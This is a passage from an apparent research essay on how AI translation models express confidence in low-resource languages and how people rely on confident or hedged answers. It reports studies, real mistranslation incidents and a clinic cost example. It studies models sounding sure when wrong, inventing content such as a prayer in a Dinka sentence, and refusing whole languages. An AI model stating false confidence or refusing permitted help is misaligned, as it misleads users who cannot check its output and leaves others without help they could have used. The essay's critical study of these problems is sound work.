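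For idioms, researchers could try several of the repairs without collecting new data. MIDAS, Kim and colleagues' idiom collection, provides multiple-choice questions in six languages, which is all that temperature scaling, thresholds and LACE require. A useful test would be whether a temperature fitted on Korean exam questions also works for Korean idioms. It may not, because a model can process an idiom's words easily and get no signal that it has missed the meaning.

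## How users rely on confident answers, and what honest partial reports would change

Better-calibrated confidence helps only if it changes what people do with an answer. A reader who can't check a translation may follow it despite its caveats. Researchers have tested how people respond to confident and hedged answers, but almost entirely in high-resource languages.

### Sounding sure in five languages

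*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured how often models sound sure when they are wrong, and how often people rely on an answer that sounds sure. GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answered the same 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. To get the models to comment on their own answers, each prompt included ten worked examples with a comment after the answer, five strong ("It must be C") and five hedged ("It might be B"). Three people per language sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak, moderate and strong, and programs trained on their labels sorted the Llama models' phrases.

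GPT-4o's phrases broadly followed the habits linguists have described in these languages. Hedges made up 59% of its phrases in Japanese, while strong phrases made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

In the second half of the study, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages, French, German and Japanese, and tested each person in that language and in English. They left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few hedges in it. Participants saw hard geography questions, such as the capital of Malawi, with only the opening words of an AI's answer ("It is most likely…"). They chose whether to use the AI's answer or look up the answer themselves later.

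| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a strong phrase | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when it used one | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| The two rates multiplied | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B was wrong when it used one | 38.0% | 62.7% | 76.8% | 69.6% |
| The two rates multiplied | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

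Rathi and colleagues call the multiplied rate "overreliance risk". It estimates how often people would follow a confident wrong answer. Participants never saw a complete answer, so nobody in the study followed a wrong one. People who saw the whole answer might recognise some of the errors, which would make the real rate lower. The two rates being multiplied also come from different questions.

With GPT-4o, the estimated risk is 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. Most of the increase comes from the model's error rate after a strong phrase, which was 1.3 times as high. Readers also relied on strong phrases 1.2 times as often, which contributed less.

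GPT-4o's answers were more reliable when it used strong phrases, but Llama's were almost no more reliable. GPT-4o got 19% of the English questions wrong overall and 11% when it sounded sure. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 41% and 38%. The prompt may partly explain this. In the example that Rathi and colleagues printed, the strong and hedged comments don't seem to match the difficulty of the questions, so a model that copied the pattern would have hedged more or less at random.

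Models rarely add such phrases unless asked. Their plain answers may be worse for users than strongly worded ones, since Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on plain answers even more. This finding supports some researchers' decision to score a missing caveat as a claim of confidence, because readers seem to treat it as one.

The Japanese participants also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Hedges are so common in Japanese that they may work more as politeness than as a warning. So a developer can't translate "I think" into another language and assume readers will be equally careful. All five languages are well resourced, as the researchers point out, and nobody knows how strongly a hedge in Hausa or Fulfulde affects readers.

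### Reading a translation without the source language

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 visitors at a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. Visitors read four of her messages in Spanish with English translations, and chose the picture that matched each message. Two of the translations contained errors. In one message, she wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages ("Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas"), but the translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages". One picture showed a floor covered in characters and the other showed notes stuck to a wall, so anyone who trusted the English would probably pick the notes.

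Visitors who knew no Spanish didn't notice any errors, not even clumsy English that other English speakers had spotted when the researchers checked the materials. Visitors with some Spanish noticed the clumsy English but not the wrong meanings, and only the 36 who knew Spanish well noticed both. Misleading translations led people with little or no Spanish to choose the wrong picture more often.

Xiao and colleagues found that people who didn't speak Spanish often relied on a translation because they had no strategy for judging it, not because they assumed it was right. A general warning that the translation may be wrong would do little to help them judge it. After each choice, the researchers told participants whether they had been right, and those who had been misled became more cautious about using the system again, but an aid worker who acts on a bad translation may never get that feedback.

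Showing the source text next to the translation doesn't solve this. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people a source text beside an easy-to-read translation or one that researchers had revised to keep more of the original. For simple stories, participants rated the more faithful version higher. For difficult literary and philosophical prose, the ratings didn't reliably differ. A reader who can't understand the source would presumably get even less from seeing it.

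Even people who know the language of a translation can miss its errors. In *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (2026), Spanish and Chinese speakers worked with AI translations of emergency messages. The Spanish version translated "doorway" as "puerta", the usual word for a door, and most of the Spanish participants chose the wrong action as a result. Only 13% of them revised that word. The sentence was good Spanish, so the others probably saw no problem with it.

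### Health workers in Rajasthan

A search found no experiment testing how speakers of a low-resource language rely on model answers. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* warns that models expose speakers of African languages to confidently wrong answers, but the study collected no data from people, so this is a prediction. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) asked people from just over half of Africa's countries about trust in AI, but it asked them in English. The paper lists this as a limitation and calls for studies in people's home languages.

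A study in Hindi comes closer to covering people with few alternatives, though Hindi has far more text than Fulfulde or Dinka. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) worked with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan. These women care for mothers and newborns, often with limited training and little quick access to expert advice. One said her supervisor was usually a few kilometres away and she rarely had a phone signal.

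Each worker read four mock chatbot answers and said whether she would follow the advice. Half of the answers across the study were wrong. On routine questions with a clear official answer, the workers said they would follow 85% of the right answers and 59% of the wrong ones. On questions where the official advice is hard to carry out locally, they said they would follow 62% of the wrong ones.

The researchers also varied whom the chatbot seemed to speak for, while keeping the advice the same.

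| The chatbot's apparent voice | Wrong answers followed, routine questions | Wrong answers followed, contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 56% | 53% |
| What most local health workers do | 57% | 80% |
| A fellow health worker's story | 90% | 100% |
| The health department | 9% | 7% |

The workers liked the fellow health worker best and the health department least. One worker accepted the chatbot's false claim that a child who misses a measles–rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this before, but accepted it because the chatbot added that a colleague from her own health centre had given the same advice.

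These percentages rest on few answers. The 9% and 7% for the health department correspond to one wrong answer out of 11 and one out of 14. The effect is still large, and Wadhwa and colleagues think the official tone made workers slow down and compare the advice with their training. A false statement about official guidelines may also be easier to catch because the workers had studied them, while nobody can check a story about an unnamed colleague.

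The mock answers differed in who seemed to be speaking but not in how much doubt they expressed, so the study doesn't show how these workers would respond to a hedged answer. It does suggest that developers who make a chatbot sound like a neighbour in a low-resource language risk increasing people's reliance on it without improving its knowledge of the language.

### Cases outside the laboratory

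The clearest documented harm, from before 2025, involved an automated translation of a Pashto-speaking woman's written asylum statement. According to the AI Incident Database, the tool changed "I" to "we", so the statement seemed to say that other people had been with her. That contradicted what she had said elsewhere, and a judge rejected her claim. Because "we" is as fluent as "I", nothing in the English would have made the judge suspect the translation. Uma Mirkhail, a translator with the charity Respond Crisis Translation, found the mistake when she went through the documents.

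Readers in Alaska noticed translation errors in disaster-aid forms because the errors were absurd. After storms in 2022, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid a California company to translate the forms into Yup'ik and Iñupiaq. Fortune (2023) reported that they contained sentences such as "Your husband is a polar bear, skinny". One passage was in Inuktitut, a language of northern Canada. Journalists at the local radio station KYUK spotted the errors when they tried to read the forms. High Country News describes the case without blaming AI, so it is evidence about unchecked translation in general. According to the Peninsula Clarion, FEMA said that nobody lost aid because of the errors, but they still hurt people. Julia Jimmie, a Yup'ik translator at KYUK, said it made her think that someone believed nobody spoke the language any more.

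A British asylum appeal in October 2026 shows how a court may come to notice machine translation, although the language involved, Arabic, is well-resourced. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, describes a witness's letter that ended with an offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format". The judge recognised this as a chatbot's closing line and asked about it. The witness explained that he had written the letter in Arabic and translated it with ChatGPT, and that his daughter had compared the two versions. Nobody identified a mistranslation, and the other side didn't argue that the evidence deserved less weight because of the AI. Without the leftover sentence, the court might have taken the English as the witness's own.

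Other concerns are still predictions. After the remains of Typhoon Halong struck western Alaska in October 2025, a company that had often worked for FEMA advertised for Yup'ik and Iñupiaq translators. The company says on its website it combines AI with human expertise. Jimmie expected AI to have trouble with Yup'ik, but FEMA wouldn't say whether it planned to use the company in Alaska, and High Country News reported no faulty translation. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes a 2025 test rather than a case of harm. Eight linguists made 655 evaluations of how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small handled refugees' questions in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish.

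Of these cases, only the Pashto one documents serious harm from machine translation of a language with little digital text. This is weak evidence that such harm is rare, because plausible errors are hard to notice. People noticed the polar bear and the stray line from a chatbot, but the pronoun error was found only because a Pashto speaker reread the file after the claim had failed. Many plausible errors probably go unnoticed because no one rereads the translation.

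### When is a doubtful translation worth using?

Suppose a clinic receives 100 messages in a language that none of its staff can read, and a model translates them. Acting on a right translation gains 1 point and acting on a wrong one costs 9. If a translation has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score from using it is

$$p - 9(1-p) = 10p - 9,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 90%. Now suppose that 50 of the messages are about appointments and the model is right about 98% of them, while the other 50 describe symptoms and it is right about 60%.

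| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use every translation | 79 | 21 | −110 |
| Refuse every message | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use only the reliable half | 49 | 1 | +40 |

An honest statement of the model's accuracy across the whole language wouldn't get the clinic to +40. The model is right 79% of the time overall, which is below the 90% the clinic needs, so the clinic would stop using it and score 0. To do better, the clinic needs a signal that separates reliable messages from unreliable ones. The signal can make some mistakes, but not many, because each unreliable message the clinic uses loses 3 points on average. If the model marks 14 of the 50 unreliable messages as reliable, the clinic ends up slightly worse off than if it had refused everything.

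Scoring a refusal as 0 assumes that an unread message does no harm. If each unread message is instead scored −4, because a patient goes without advice, then refusing everything scores −400, using only the reliable half scores −160, and using every translation scores −110. Using every translation is then the best of the three options, even though a fifth of the translations are wrong. The confidence at which a translation is worth using drops from 90% to 50%.

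So the right threshold depends on what the user would do without the translation, and the model usually lacks that information. This is a reason to report how reliable each translation is and let the user decide. A report also makes a fourth policy possible, because the clinic needs to know which half of the translations is reliable. It could then trust that half and call a telephone interpreter to settle the meaning of each remaining message. If each call subtracts 2 points, the total would be −10.

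### What a partial report could look like

A percentage for each message still doesn't show which part of it is doubtful. Gemini turned a Dinka sentence about drive-in tests on 19 March into one about the "month of Kol" and a prayer. The invented example below shows what a partial-understanding report might look like for that sentence, assuming the model really did recognise the parts it got right.

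| Part of the sentence | Status | What the reader would see |
|---|---|---|
| "19" | Known | A number, here probably a day |
| Testing | Guessed | The sentence seems to be about tests |
| "Kol" | Not read | A Dinka word, left as it is. It may be a month |
| The remaining words | Not read | No translation. They may say where, or for whom |

An aid worker who read this report would learn less than the fluent translation seemed to offer, but nearly all of what she learned would be true. She would also know what to ask a Dinka speaker. The prayer would no longer appear, because the model would have to link it to particular Dinka words and couldn't. A report on a proverb would need separate entries for the wording and the lesson.

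It is difficult to get a model to fill in the table truthfully. It might mark things it made up as "known", much as the recipe translation with the soap nuts did by flagging only one word. The report could then mislead readers more than a plain translation would.

Even an accurate report has to be in a form that people can use. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish to decide whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were safe. Participants decided once without help, then again with one of four kinds of feedback. One kind was a table of questions about the English text, each answered once from the original and once from the Spanish translated back into English, with colour showing where the two answers differed.

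| Feedback | Right decisions | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |
| Translation back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Explanation written by a model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% |

Highlighting was the only kind of feedback that didn't significantly improve decisions. That isn't surprising, since the participants couldn't read the highlighted Spanish words. Highlights might work better for someone translating from Dinka into English, because they would be on the English words. Ki and colleagues say that people who read only the language of the translation need a separate study, and that translating back wouldn't help them.

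Participants rated the written explanations just as helpful as the table of questions, but the explanations led more of them to abandon a correct decision. A developer who chose a format based on users' preferences could therefore pick the wrong one, as the health workers' preference for the friendly chatbot also suggests.

The results support feedback that lets people make the comparison themselves. For the Dinka sentence, this could be a list of questions and answers, such as "What is it about? Probably tests. Where? Not read." An aid worker mostly wants answers to questions like these. But all four kinds of feedback came from programs that handle Spanish well. For Dinka, both the translation back into English and the explanation could be as wrong as the original translation.

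Park, Farooq and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Translation Tasks*, built a simpler display that colours each translated word by the model's output probability, with cool colours for high probability and warm colours for low. They tested it with small, older models translating from English into German, French and Romanian. Average confidence usually fell between 0.7 and 0.9, a range they found hard to interpret. The display would have a more serious problem with Dinka, because it could show an invented phrase in a reassuring blue if the phrase followed naturally from the preceding English.

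### Refusing or warning

*Lost in the Tower of Babel* proposes that developers publish a list of supported languages for each model version, and that models decline to work in any others. The main argument is that a model that attempts every language looks cooperative when it should disclose its weakness. A refusal at least makes the problem obvious and may send the user to a human translator.

Sometimes no interpreter can be found. Fresnoland (2026) reported on an Indigenous man in immigration detention in California for whom several organisations tried and failed to find one. Relatives eventually helped his lawyers explain his rights, and he was free within days. Since August 2025, the US agency that handles immigration applications has required people to bring their own interpreters to interviews. Little's *The Constitution promises an interpreter for fair trials* describes two Guatemalan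 farmworkers whom immigration officers arrested in Oregon in October 2025. They spoke Mam, a Mayan language, and signed papers they didn't understand.

It isn't clear that a model would have helped the farmworkers. A rough translation might have warned them against signing, or it might have wrongly reassured them. But people in their position may have to choose between a doubtful translation and none, as in the version of the clinic example where each unread message loses 4 points. Even when an interpreter is available, minority communities often choose machine translation over an interpreter they don't know, according to research cited in *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*.

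A model that refuses to work in a whole language withholds help with simpler text, such as appointment messages, as well as with harder text, such as descriptions of symptoms. It may also be wrong about which languages to refuse, as Llama was when it denied knowing Welsh.

If every answer in Dinka carries the same caveat, the caveat can't help anyone choose between answers, and people may stop reading it. The Japanese results suggest this could happen, since readers gave hedges less weight in the language where hedges are more common. That evidence is indirect, because it comes from a single experiment that didn't follow participants through months of repeated warnings. A caveat that identifies the part of a sentence the model couldn't read should be harder to ignore than a standard line about possible mistakes, though this too needs testing.

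Whether a model should refuse or warn probably depends on the user. A government agency that wants to publish a form in Yup'ik can usually pay a translator, and thousands of people may depend on the result. Refusing the agency, or insisting that a speaker check the text, does little harm compared with the damage a bad translation could do. But for someone who has just received a letter she can't read, a rough translation with its gaps marked may be the best she can get.

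To tell these cases apart, a model would do better to ask what the translation is for than to rely on its direction alone. Direction is some guide, since agencies tend to need text translated into a small language and aid workers from one, and models translate into these languages much worse than from them. But the Mam farmworkers would have needed their papers translated into Mam, so a rule based only on direction would have refused the people with the fewest alternatives.

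### What language communities ask for

The Alaska Native and other Indigenous experts who spoke to High Country News worried at least as much about control as about accuracy. Morgan Gray, a member of the Chickasaw Nation and a policy analyst at Arizona State University, said that a tribal nation needs complete information about how an AI system will work and which of the nation's data it might use. It also needs time to consider the effects, and the right to refuse even well-meaning outsiders.

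Sally Samson, a Yup'ik professor of Yup'ik language and culture at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, doubted that AI could master Yup'ik syntax and worried that it would miss the Yup'ik worldview, including the respect that shapes how people speak to elders. A confidence score for the literal meaning wouldn't address that second concern. A report with a separate entry for social meaning could at least show that the model had only guessed at it.

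FEMA says that since the 2022 translations, it has switched to using only Alaska-based companies for Alaska Native languages and now has a second person review every translation. Both changes let speakers of the language catch errors before the public sees them, which no model's self-report can guarantee. FEMA didn't answer directly when High Country News asked whether it had rules on AI or on Indigenous data.

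These experts don't reject the technology itself. An Anishinaabe roboticist has designed a robot that helps children learn Anishinaabemowin, and a Choctaw computer scientist has built a chatbot that converses in Choctaw. In both projects, Indigenous people develop the systems and decide how to use them, and they can also decide what a system should leave unanswered.

A few experts and one news report can't represent thousands of language communities, and a Fulfulde-speaking trader may just want a better translation. But even honest partial reports would raise the question of who owns speakers' corrections. Crystal Hill-Pennington, who teaches Native law in Fairbanks, worries that companies will train AI on Indigenous translators' work and profit from it without them. When speakers fill in a part that a model marked as "not read", they produce the kind of data that developers need to train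 the next model. The developer would have to agree with the speakers' community beforehand on who owns those corrections and what anyone may do with them.
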